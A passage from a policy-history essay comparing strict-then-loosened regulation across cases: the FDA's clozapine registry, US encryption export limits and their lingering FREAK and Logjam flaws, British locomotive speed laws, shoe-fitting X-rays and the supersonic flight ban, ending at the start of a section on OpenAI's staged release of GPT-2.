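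Doctors who used the programme were less hostile. Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 196 physicians in 2022 and early 2023 for *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*. About two-thirds said the benefits of certification and of the testing requirement outweighed the drawbacks, and 77% thought the testing requirement clinically necessary, though 60% said it often delayed treatment. Only 30% of the doctors contacted responded, and all of them had prescribed clozapine recently, so the survey left out doctors who had stopped prescribing it because of the paperwork.

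### The vote and the end of the programme

In November 2024 the FDA asked a joint meeting of two advisory committees whether the programme was still needed. They heard 29 speakers from the public, including patients and parents. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) record a 14 to 1 vote against requiring doctors and pharmacies to document blood results in the registry, and another 14 to 1 vote against requiring education through it. Most members still wanted doctors to test patients' blood, but expected them to do so without a registry, as they already did with other risky drugs. Some would accept a few missed tests if more patients got treatment.

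Several members also thought that the focus on neutropenia made doctors overlook clozapine's other dangers. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, hoped for ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024).

The member who voted to keep the documentation rule wanted a simpler version for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, with an exception for patients who would otherwise get no treatment. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a non-profit research centre, made a similar case in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Joint Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). She said that many physicians do not read drug labels or do not remember them, and that some universities had followed the programme even while the FDA was not enforcing it. She argued that this showed the requirement influenced doctors, and that good testing during those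 years did not prove they would keep testing once the requirement ended.

Her argument is good, and it applies best to doctors with little experience of the drug. The panel was less sure how much nurse practitioners and physician assistants knew about neutropenia, because the FDA's studies had not included them. A rule for the first 18 weeks would have covered most of the danger and spared long-term patients most of the burden. But it would also have kept the obstacle that new patients and new prescribers meet first.

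The FDA went further than the dissenters wanted. On February 24, 2025, it announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, which it formally removed on June 13. The FDA (2025) justified this by saying that doctors understood the risk better than in 1989 and that the drug's label was now enough to control it. The label still carries the agency's most prominent type of warning, along with advice to test weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then monthly for as long as treatment lasts. But a missed test no longer stops the pharmacy from supplying the drug.

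The early evidence on prescribing is mildly encouraging. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, used the records of 201,335 US adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The rate of new prescriptions did not jump when the policy changed, but it then climbed, averaging 15 per 10,000 person-months after February 2025 compared with 10 before. The share of patients with a clozapine prescription rose only from 6% to 7%. The average number of new users each month fell from 154 to 140 because the database recorded fewer patients who could have started the drug, so part of the rise in the rate may come from changes in the records. The study did not measure neutropenia or deaths, so it cannot show whether patients are now less safe.

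The psychiatrist who led the Finnish study said in an October 2026 interview that prescribing had become easier but had not changed fundamentally. Rubio (2026), in *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination*, named payment as a major remaining obstacle. Clinics have to arrange blood tests and referrals to heart and blood specialists, but the usual billing rules don't let them charge for much of that work.

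### Why the rule lasted

The original rule was reasonable given what doctors knew in 1989. Four years later, Alvir's study showed that most cases came in the first three months, but the FDA took another twelve years to let long-term patients test monthly. Its reviews changed how often patients had to give blood, but the agency did not begin a full re-evaluation of the programme until September 2023. The notice reproduced in the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) gives the long suspension of enforcement as one of the reasons. That suspension, which followed the failure of a computer system, first showed that patients could get clozapine without the registry's permission.

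The FAA had tied its limits on airliners to a shutdown rate it could measure, but the FDA could not tell what its clozapine registry achieved. Farchione told the advisers that neither the agency nor the manufacturers had been able to determine how much the registry reduced the risk, partly because it had never been fully in force. A low death rate did not show that the registry worked, because doctors might have tested patients without it. Officials who would be blamed for a death after the rules were loosened had little reason to press for an answer.

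The evidence the FDA did collect came mostly from people inside the programme, and no registry included patients whose doctors had never offered them clozapine. According to Citeline's *Beyond The REMS*, advisers and patient advocates said that the FDA and the manufacturers should also have surveyed doctors who did not prescribe the drug and patients who did not take it.

The review *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* uses the programme as a case study of such inertia. The term fits the registry better than the early blood tests, which still look worthwhile. It also fits the advice that remains in the US, where regulators stopped enforcing the testing schedule but their label still recommends a test every month for life. In January 2025 Verdoux and colleagues were still asking European regulators to relax the schedule of monthly tests for life, and Preusch and colleagues report that the European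 Medicines Agency now permits annual tests after two years without neutropenia.

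## Encryption exports: weaker keys for foreign users, 1992 to 2000

From 1992, American companies could get quick permission to sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were short enough to break. The government allowed longer keys in stages and largely stopped limiting their length in January 2000. The effect of these limits is even harder to judge than that of the FDA's clozapine registry, which prevented an unknown number of deaths. The benefit of the limits was that intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages, and the agencies kept their successes secret.

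### Keys and munitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, stored as a string of binary digits, or bits. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try possible keys until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the time needed to try them all. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so trying every key takes 65,536 times as long. A machine that could try all the 56-bit keys in a day would need about 13 billion billion years to try all the 128-bit ones.

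*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains why US law treated encryption as a munition. After the Second World War, almost all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments and their armed forces, so officials put all of it on the same list as weapons. An exporter needed a separate licence that named the final customer, and getting one could take weeks or months. Software companies sold through dealers and often did not know who that customer was.

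Banks and other businesses came to need encryption as their computers began exchanging data, but encryption stayed on the weapons list. Officials tried to separate civilian from military products by the strength of their encryption. This worked badly because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with a commercial interest in exports, so their account comes from one side of the dispute.

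### From 40 bits to any length

Before 1992, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used the weapons rules to block nearly all exports of encryption and even some antivirus software, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). In July 1992, the NSA reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. It allowed fast export approval for mass-market programs that used one of two encryption methods owned by RSA Data Security, with a key of no more than 40 bits. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* reported critics' warning that such short keys would create "a false sense of security".

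When web browsers arrived a few years later, Netscape published a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and an international version with 40-bit keys. Americans had to confirm that they were eligible for the stronger version, and many used the international one instead. Selling two versions was expensive for software companies and showed foreign customers that they were getting the weaker one. Companies that made more than half their sales abroad therefore had reason to sell one weak product everywhere. Diffie and Landau conclude that the export rules kept strong encryption from Americans too, although no law restricted its use at home.

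In 1993 the government proposed a different arrangement, an 80-bit system called Clipper, in which two federal agencies would hold copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could read messages. Few people bought it. In 1996 the government tried again with key recovery, in which a trusted third party, or sometimes the user's own organisation, would keep the means to unlock the data.

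The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved export control of most civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted a plan to build or market key recovery and showed every six months that they were meeting its milestones. Flamm's *Deciphering the Cryptography Debate* (1997) reports that several early supporters abandoned the scheme within months, partly because officials wanted to review confidential business plans in detail. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* says the government offset the move to the more trade-friendly department by giving the FBI and the NSA what amounted to a veto over exports.

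| Rule | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with fast approval |
| December 1996 | 56 bits with an approved key-recovery plan; any length if the product had key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56 bits without a plan; 128 bits or more to banks, insurers and other financial institutions, health bodies and online merchants in 46 countries |
| January 2000 | Any length to customers other than governments; widely sold products to governments too |

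The later changes still excluded countries that the United States listed as supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) also kept a technical review for most products, but a company could usually ship to non-government customers 30 days after applying unless officials objected.

### Breaking the permitted keys in public

Specialists knew from the start that 40-bit keys gave little protection. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a single personal computer could find one in about a month. Public demonstrations later made the weakness widely known. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a Netscape session. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university workstations to find another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

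A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so at Goldberg's speed the search would have taken about 26 years. But volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found a 56-bit key in June 1997, less than five months after the contest began. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. In January 1999 the same machine and a network of volunteers together took just over 22 hours. The government had stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit exports a few weeks earlier.

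A fixed limit on key length also became stricter in practice every year because computers became faster. Flamm wrote that the power of commercial supercomputers was almost doubling annually, which cancelled about one bit of protection a year. By that measure, a 56-bit key in 1998 was about as safe as a 50-bit key in 1992. About six of the 16 bits that exporters had gained therefore only made up for faster computers.

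### Lost messages and lost sales

Short keys could help the intelligence agencies even if the agencies did not break every message. Their equipment had only a fraction of a second to identify which intercepted messages were worth recording. Encryption marked a message as interesting when few people used it, but if most people encrypted their messages, even with weak keys, the agencies would have to store far too much. Diffie and Landau think that even 40-bit encryption would have been a serious obstacle if a few percent of the world's communications had used it.

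Police worried instead that they would obtain a court order for a wiretap and then be unable to understand what they recorded. In 1996 President Clinton cited foreign policy, national security and international crime as reasons for export controls. In practice, the police and the intelligence agencies wanted conflicting things. Key recovery might help police with a named suspect, but agencies that were secretly monitoring foreign communications in bulk could hardly ask a foreign court for each key. Diffie and Landau say the agencies lost enthusiasm for the policy as it moved closer to what the police wanted.

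American companies feared losing customers to foreign competitors that could sell stronger products. The Software Publishers Association estimated in 1992 that encryption sales could pass $5 billion a year within five years, though this was what the industry hoped to sell, not an estimate of the business it lost because of the rules. Privacy advocates objected to giving the government a way into everyone's records, and the argument cut across party lines. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Policy Debate* (1996) describes Christian conservatives and civil-liberties liberals uniting against Cold War Republicans and Clinton loyalists.

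Weak keys also exposed lawful commerce to criminals and foreign spies. Flamm argued that the United States, which depended more on computer networks than any other country, probably had the most to lose from poor protection. The benefit to American intelligence therefore had to be weighed against what foreign intelligence agencies could learn about Americans.

At Congress's request, the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, spent 18 months studying the advantages and disadvantages of wider encryption. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members received security clearances, and many had worked in government, so opponents of the controls expected it to side with the administration. Its 1996 report instead concluded that the advantages outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit products easily. This is better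 evidence than the industry's complaints, because most of the panel could consult classified material. The administration nevertheless announced the key-recovery condition that autumn.

### Encryption from elsewhere

The foreign-availability objection is that blocking a sale is pointless if the customer can buy an equivalent product in another country. US export controls on ordinary civilian goods took this into account, but controls on weapons did not. When responsibility for encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, companies might have expected to benefit from the civilian approach.

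President Clinton ruled out foreign availability as a reason to loosen the controls. His order, which the Bureau of Export Administration quotes, stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that neither the public nor the courts could examine the facts about those products without exposing classified information. The government may have had good evidence, but companies had no way to prove the government wrong.

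The objection is strongest for people determined to hide something, who could buy a foreign product or use PGP, a free email encryption program with long keys that had spread over the internet since 1991. It is weaker for everyone else, because most people use whatever protection comes with their software. A limit on American products could therefore keep much ordinary traffic readable even though strong encryption was available elsewhere. Most of these users were doing nothing wrong, so the limit was most effective against the people the police had least reason to worry about.

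Flamm also argued that the intelligence agencies could lose more access in the long run than they gained if export limits handed the market to unfamiliar foreign products. American engineers would understand American products well, including the mistakes customers made in using them.

### Stronger keys for banks

Banks got stronger encryption before the general public did. By mid-1997, officials were announcing exceptions for banks, specialised financial software and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies almost weekly. Browser makers included 128-bit encryption in their export browsers, but the browsers used it only when a website presented a special certificate, which approved banks could obtain. A customer in Paris could use the same browser with strong encryption at her bank's website and weak encryption everywhere else.

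At the end of 1998 the government extended the exception to health bodies and online merchants, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records. The exception was an early form of verified access, which AI companies now offer to some professionals. It was easy to apply to banks, because governments already license them and they clearly needed to protect payments. It did much less for lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups that had equally good reasons for secrecy but belonged to no approved category.

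Flamm complained that officials made these exceptions case by case, and that companies had to guess the policy from incomplete and sometimes inaccurate press reports. An exception for trusted users can relieve pressure on a general limit but leave outsiders unable to tell how to qualify. In January 2000 the government made the separate exceptions part of its general permission.

### Publishing source code

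Controls on software also raised the question of whether the government could stop someone publishing a program. A federal grand jury investigated Philip Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP, for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code (the text that programmers write and a computer translates into instructions it can run) as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the publication.

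The 1996 rule made the odd distinction between printed and electronic code official. Anyone could export a printed book of encryption code, but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. The government kept the option of controlling printed code that a computer could scan.

Daniel Bernstein sued over the controls while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish an encryption method electronically and argued that requiring a licence first violated his right to free speech. A federal district court agreed, as did an appeals court panel in 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could review the case, but the government changed its rules before the review took place. From January 2000, programmers could post most freely available source code online if they notified the government. This gave them most of what they wanted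 in practice, but left no Supreme Court ruling on whether the earlier controls had been constitutional.

### What the delay bought

The government loosened its export limits because the internet had made encryption essential to commerce, programmers around the world could add it to freely shared software, and the government had lost political support for the limits. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good protection, which companies were unlikely to build if they could not export it. The limits were loosened even though nobody had found by 2000 that strong encryption was less useful to spies and criminals than officials had feared. In 1999 a bill to loosen the rules passed all five committees with jurisdiction over it. Vice President Gore, who wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, then announced that the administration would make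 similar changes itself, which let it keep the power to adjust the rules without asking Congress.

In June 2000 the European Union agreed to end most controls on encryption trade with its members and close partners, and the United States matched it within weeks. The United States loosened its controls to keep up with competitors, so this change is not evidence that starting with strict limits was valuable.

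The controls probably gave the agencies more years of readable messages. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, say it succeeded for forty of its fifty years, and that even in 2000 only a tiny fraction of the world's communications was encrypted. They also blame the slow spread of encryption on the cost of building it into communication systems, so the controls explain only part of the delay. There is no public record of what the agencies read during those extra years, so the benefit cannot be compared with the sales and protection that other people lost.

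Later events suggest that the loss of access was less complete than the agencies had feared. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001. A senator proposed new controls a few weeks after the attacks, but neither the Bush administration nor his colleagues joined him. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) argue that leaked NSA documents are consistent with the agency having broken some widely used encryption with keys much longer than the export limits had allowed. If they are right, the NSA had found other ways to read at least some of this more strongly encrypted traffic.

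### Weak keys on the web in 2015

The export rules still affected software long after the government abandoned them. To meet the limits, engineers had added a deliberately weakened mode, called export-grade encryption, to the standards that browsers and web servers use to set up a secure connection. These standards use one key to scramble the data and another type of key to agree on the first. The second type has to be much longer, because mathematicians know faster ways to break it than trying every possibility, but the weakened mode limited it to 512 bits. By 2015, academic researchers could readily break keys of that length.

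In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker push some browsers into using weakened export-grade encryption with any server that still accepted it. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that the servers at risk included 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates, 26.3% of all secure web servers and 9.6% of the million most popular domains. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the exposed websites included those of the NSA, the White House and the US tax authority. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes the same weakness in a server involved in online voting for an Australian state election that month.

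Two months later Adrian and colleagues announced Logjam, a related flaw in the standard itself that affected all modern browsers. It put at risk 8.4% of the million most popular domains and 14.8% of mail servers that offered encrypted delivery. Browser makers responded by rejecting the short keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) explains that many administrators had kept the old mode so that their servers would work with outdated software. Popular server programs had also supplied it by default.

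These figures are the number of servers at risk, not the number of people spied on. The government is also not solely to blame, since software makers and administrators had fifteen years to remove a mode that nobody needed. But the mode existed only because the export rules had required it. The argument for starting strict assumes that people can undo a restriction once they no longer want it. In this case the government lifted the legal limit in a day, but the weakness that the limit had created in other people's systems remained.

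How quickly that weakness disappeared depended on who ran the server. The share of trusted servers exposed to FREAK soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, because most of the exposed servers belonged to a few large networks that deliver content for many websites. Among the million most popular domains, it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. Six years later, *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) found export-grade encryption on some of the worst-configured websites. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in the current move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. By March 2026, more than 75% of domains with encryption probably managed by a hosting or delivery company supported the new method, compared with less than 10% of domains whose owners probably managed it themselves.

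## Three cases that do not fit: road locomotives, shoe-fitting X-rays and supersonic flight

Recombinant DNA, twin-engine airliners, clozapine and encryption exports all began under strict limits that officials later loosened. Other technologies had different histories, and leaving them out makes the pattern look more general than it is. Parliament tightened its first speed limits for British road vehicles after four years. Shoe shops X-rayed children's feet for more than three decades with almost no limits. The FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over US land was still in force in October 2026.

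### Road locomotives and the red flag

In the British road laws of the 1860s, a locomotive was a vehicle that moved under mechanical power, nearly always a heavy steam engine for farm work. Contractors took these engines from farm to farm to plough fields, and using horses to pull a machine that could drive itself made little sense. The Locomotive Act of 1861 set a speed limit of 10 miles per hour in the country and 5 in towns. T. R. Nicholson's history *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982) traces the Act to negotiations in Parliament between various interests.

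In 1865, Parliament repealed the speed limits in the *Locomotive Act 1861* and made the rules much stricter. The new limits were 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each engine also needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, and help them get their horses past. People feared that the engines would frighten horses, block narrow lanes and cause fatal accidents.

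In 1878 Parliament reduced the distance to 20 yards and dropped the national requirement for a flag, but kept the speed limits. Some local authorities still demanded flags, and West Sussex wanted one behind the engine as well as in front. *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), a local history by Worcester People and Places, describes how Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, exploited the lack of a minimum size for the flag. He gave his small son a pencil with a one-inch strip of red ribbon on it, which infuriated the police.

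Parliament freed cars from the old rules in 1896 by creating a new class of "light locomotives" weighing less than three tons. Nobody had to walk in front of these. The Act, reproduced in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, allowed up to 14 miles per hour unless regulations set a lower limit, and the government chose 12. Heavy engines stayed under the old rules. In 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* was still advising employers to give their drivers a list of regulations that began with the 1865 limits of 4 and 2 miles per hour. By then, according to Commercial Motor, a locomotive meant roughly a vehicle of more than five tons or one that pulled more than one trailer.

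So Parliament exempted a different kind of vehicle, which hardly anyone had imagined when the limits were written, rather than loosening the limits because 30 years of experience had shown that steam engines were safer than people had feared.

### Did the flag law hold back British cars?

Writers often blame the flag law for Britain's late start in making cars, which is plausible for the early 1890s. French firms were selling petrol cars by 1891, but British law required anyone driving one on the road to follow a person on foot. Few people would pay for a car on those terms. The businessman Harry Lawson bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895 and campaigned to change the law. A British Daimler company followed in 1896. Lawson had money at stake, but he was probably right that the law hurt sales.

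The law is harder to blame for anything earlier or later. Steam coaches had carried passengers on British roads in the 1830s, but they had almost disappeared before Parliament passed the first of these Acts. Parliament exempted cars about ten years after Carl Benz patented a practical one in 1886. By 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 motor vehicles a year, fewer than France but more than Germany. In *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962), the economic historian S. B. Saul put much of the blame for the industry's weaknesses on firms that cared more about refined engineering than about efficient production.

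The law therefore probably delayed British carmakers by a few years. A better argument that it did more harm concerns vehicles that were never built. Between 1865 and 1890 an engineer with an idea for a light, fast steam carriage had little reason to develop it, since the law would have limited it to walking pace. How much this mattered is unknown, because abandoned ideas leave few records. But the loss would have come from the law's definition, which covered every self-propelled vehicle, however light, rather than from the strictness of its rules for 10-ton engines.

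### The end of the speed limit and its return

Parliament raised the limit for cars to 20 miles per hour in 1903 and, in the same Act, introduced vehicle registration and driving licences. By the late 1920s so many drivers ignored the limit that its critics thought it was bringing the law into contempt. The Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished it for cars from the start of 1931. In 1934 Parliament brought back a limit for towns, and the new limit of 30 miles per hour took effect in March 1935.

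| Year | Speed limit for cars | Road deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 20 mph | 7,305 |
| 1931 | None | 6,691 |
| 1932 | None | 6,667 |
| 1933 | None | 7,202 |
| 1934 | None | 7,343 |
| 1935 | 30 mph in towns from March | 6,502 |
| 1936 | 30 mph in towns | 6,561 |

These figures do not show that abolishing the limit caused deaths. Deaths fell by 8% in the first year without it, perhaps because the old limit had little effect on how fast people drove. The 1930 Act also required drivers to insure against injuring others, and the government published the first Highway Code in 1931. Deaths then rose by 10% between 1932 and 1934, to a record. They fell by 11% in 1935, but new drivers also had to start passing a test that year, and towns were marking out pedestrian crossings.

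About half of the people killed in 1934 were pedestrians, which supports Parliament's change of mind better than the total number of deaths does. A 20 mph limit was too low for an empty country road, but removing it meant that only the general laws against dangerous driving restrained drivers in streets full of people on foot. Parliament had loosened the limit too far in towns, so it brought back a limit there but not on the open road. The correction took four years and could not undo any extra deaths in that time.

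### X-rays in shoe shops

A fluoroscope shows a moving X-ray image on a glowing screen. In 1920 Jacob Lowe, an American doctor, demonstrated one for fitting shoes at a trade convention in Boston, and manufacturers were soon selling similar machines to shops. The customer, often a child, stood at a wooden cabinet about four feet high and put both feet into a slot. The child, a parent and the sales assistant could each look through a viewer and watch the toes wiggle inside the new shoes.

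By the early 1950s, shops had about 10,000 shoe-fitting X-ray machines in the United States, 3,000 in Britain, 1,500 in Switzerland and 1,000 in Canada. No law required the makers to show that the machines were safe. Yet doctors had known since the late 1890s that X-rays could burn skin, and several early X-ray workers had died of cancer.

Surveys eventually found that American machines exposed a customer's feet to an average of 13 roentgens, a unit of X-ray exposure, in a typical 20-second viewing. The worst machine gave 116. British machines gave roughly a tenth of the American average. About 300 roentgens can disturb the growth of a child's bones. A child would reach that total after 23 viewings on the average American machine, but after only three on the worst. Small doses spread over months usually do less damage than the same amount at once, so the figure of 23 overstates the danger.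 The figure of three is alarming because a child trying on several pairs of shoes could have that many viewings in an afternoon.

In 1946 the American Standards Association, which wrote voluntary standards for industry, recommended that shoe-fitting machines give no more than 2 roentgens in a five-second viewing and that a child have no more than 12 viewings a year. Machines gave an average of 13 roentgens in 20 seconds, or more than 3 in five seconds. The annual limit was hard to follow because a shop could not know how often a child had used the machines elsewhere. In 1949 the physician Louis Hempelmann warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that using the machines without controls was dangerous and could damage children's growing feet. Pennsylvania became the first US state to ban them in 1957, and 33 states had done so by 1970. Some machines stayed in use elsewhere until about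 1970.

### Why nobody saw the harm

Customers felt nothing when the X-rays passed through their feet. A cancer caused by radiation can take decades to appear, and it looks the same as one with another cause. Shops kept no record of whom they had X-rayed, so researchers could not track the customers' health afterwards.

Even a careful study of the staff might have missed any harm. American assistants received an average of about 7 thousandths of a roentgen a week at pelvis height, from X-rays that scattered or leaked out of the cabinet. If the whole body received that dose, ten years of work would, by the usual rule for estimating radiation risk, raise a person's risk of cancer by about 0.2 percentage points, or two extra cases among 1,000 assistants. About 400 of the 1,000 would develop cancer at some point anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by 15 in either direction.

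Doctors reported a few severe injuries. A woman who modelled shoes lost a leg after a radiation burn, and a British shop worker developed damaged skin on her foot. These people had been exposed far more than ordinary customers, so their injuries are little help in judging how many children were harmed. The number might be small, since feet are fairly resistant to cancer caused by radiation, but there is no good estimate.

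Waiting for visible victims was therefore a poor way to learn whether the machines were dangerous. Measuring the dose and comparing it with what doctors already knew about X-rays did reveal the danger. Somebody could have done that before the machines went on sale, when doctors knew much less about low doses but enough about burns. Customers would also have lost very little from a delay, because an assistant can check the fit of a shoe by pressing on the toe. Starting with strict limits would therefore have been sensible even if the chance of serious harm was low. The limits came too late because shops did not need anyone's permission to start using the machines.

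### The sonic booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates pressure waves that merge into two sharp jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People below hear these jumps as a sonic boom, a loud crack like thunder. Engineers measure its strength as the extra air pressure at ground level, in pounds per square foot. In the early 1960s manufacturers expected most long flights to become supersonic, and the US government wanted to know whether people would put up with the noise.

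From February 1964 the FAA and the Air Force sent military jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day, producing 1,253 sonic booms in six months. Flights usually began at 7 a.m., and there were none at night. The plan called for booms of 1 to 1.5 pounds per square foot for the first 12 weeks and 1.5 to 2 after that. In the first 14 weeks, the booms broke 147 windows in the city's two tallest buildings. The agencies ended the test early after complaints about damage.

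Interviewers questioned nearly 3,000 residents three times. At first about 90% thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day, but by the end only 73% did. The official report still stated that an overwhelming majority would accept the booms, which was a generous reading. The FAA had picked a city where an Air Force base and its own training centre provided many of the jobs, and where the chamber of commerce held a dinner to celebrate being chosen. Residents elsewhere would probably have been less patient, and the tests had not included booms at night.

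The survey also could not show why opinion got worse. The booms were supposed to become stronger at about the time people were tiring of them, so either strength or repetition could explain the change. A better design would have kept the strength constant in one district and raised it in another. The test gave the FAA a strong reason to protect the public, but without that comparison the agency could not use it to determine how strong a boom people would tolerate.

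### A ban on speed instead of noise

In March 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal to replace the ban, the agency used speed as a proxy for sonic booms because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited. An inspector could check an aircraft's speed much more easily than its noise along a 2,000-mile route.

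The FAA also said in 1973 that supersonic flight without a boom at ground level might become possible, and it offered special permission partly so that future aircraft could demonstrate this. The ban therefore began much like the cases that fit the pattern, with an expectation of change and a way to collect evidence. But it included no way to learn what residents would tolerate, because the FAA grants the permissions to individual aircraft for research and testing in isolated areas, where few people live.

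Using speed as a proxy for noise also weakened the incentive to build a quieter aircraft. A company that cut the boom to a tenth of Concorde's would have faced the same ban. A noise limit would have given it a target, as the FAA gave engine makers when it published a shutdown rate for twin-engine airliners. In 2026 the FAA still lacked data on what level of boom people would tolerate, the same gap it had cited as a reason for the ban 53 years earlier.

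The ban was only one reason for the missing evidence. Government research could continue, and in 2003 NASA reduced a military jet's boom by about a third by reshaping its nose. Supersonic airliners were also a poor business. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, before the ban. Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026) notes that Concorde, the only supersonic passenger jet to reach the market, needed heavy subsidies from Britain and France and still charged $7,000 for a round trip. A noise limit in 1973 instead of a ban might have produced nothing for decades, but it would have let manufacturers find out whether a quiet aircraft could make a profit.

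### The order to repeal the ban

On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise limit. The deadline for repeal was December 3, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency did not publish its proposal until July 2, 2026. The proposal would let operators fly faster than sound over land if they showed that the pressure from their booms would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level. Concorde produced up to 1.94, almost 18 times as much.

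The FAA expects the first operators to meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 660 miles per hour in the cold air where airliners cruise and about 760 in the warmer air near the ground. An aircraft flying at 740 is supersonic at its own height but slower than sound at ground level, and its shock waves can bend back upwards before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025. The crew needs accurate information about wind and temperature along the whole route, because a change in either can let the boom reach the ground. Aircraft using the technique also cannot fly anywhere near Concorde's cruising speed of about 1,350 miles per hour.

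The FAA chose the figure of 0.11 by combining NASA's measurements of Mach cutoff flights with a 1980 study of faint booms that reached New England from Concorde. At that level, the booms were too weak to hear or were heard only as a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise. The limit is therefore set where the boom effectively disappears, which is not necessarily where people stop minding it. Aerospace America points out that the FAA is proposing a maximum pressure, not a decibel limit or a standard for human annoyance. The new rule would still use a proxy for the harm, but a much closer one than speed.

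Boom Supersonic told Reason that it was "thrilled" and would comment once it had assessed the details. The FAA had held eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations before writing the proposal. The public had until August 17 to comment. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental and anti-noise groups were already signalling opposition. Because the limit is so low, these groups would have more reason to question whether operators can stay within it in changing weather than to object to the noise it permits.

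Before passenger service can start, the FAA must finalize its proposed rule and also set noise standards for take-off and landing, which it planned to propose later in 2026. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reported that the agency aimed to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027. In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights that produce no boom at ground level, but the Senate had not voted on it when the FAA proposed lifting the ban.

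NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft may provide the evidence that the ban had made hard to get. Its long nose keeps its shock waves from merging, so it should make a soft sound instead of a bang at speeds well above those that Mach cutoff allows. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reported in late October that the aircraft had made 41 flights and reached 1.53 times the speed of sound. NASA was preparing to measure its noise, and would then fly it over selected communities and ask residents what they thought. Until regulators have those answers, the FAA does not intend to allow ordinary flights with booms above 0.11, however soft they sound. The International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish its standard for quieter booms before 2031.

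## GPT-2 and GPT-3: release in stages, 2019 to 2021

In February 2019, OpenAI decided not to publish its new language model, GPT-2, in full. The decision applied only to OpenAI, unlike the FAA's ban on supersonic flight, which applied to every civil aircraft over US land.

### Withholding the largest model

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, reported that users needed a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore published a smaller version,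 with 124 million parameters, and withheld the dataset and training code.

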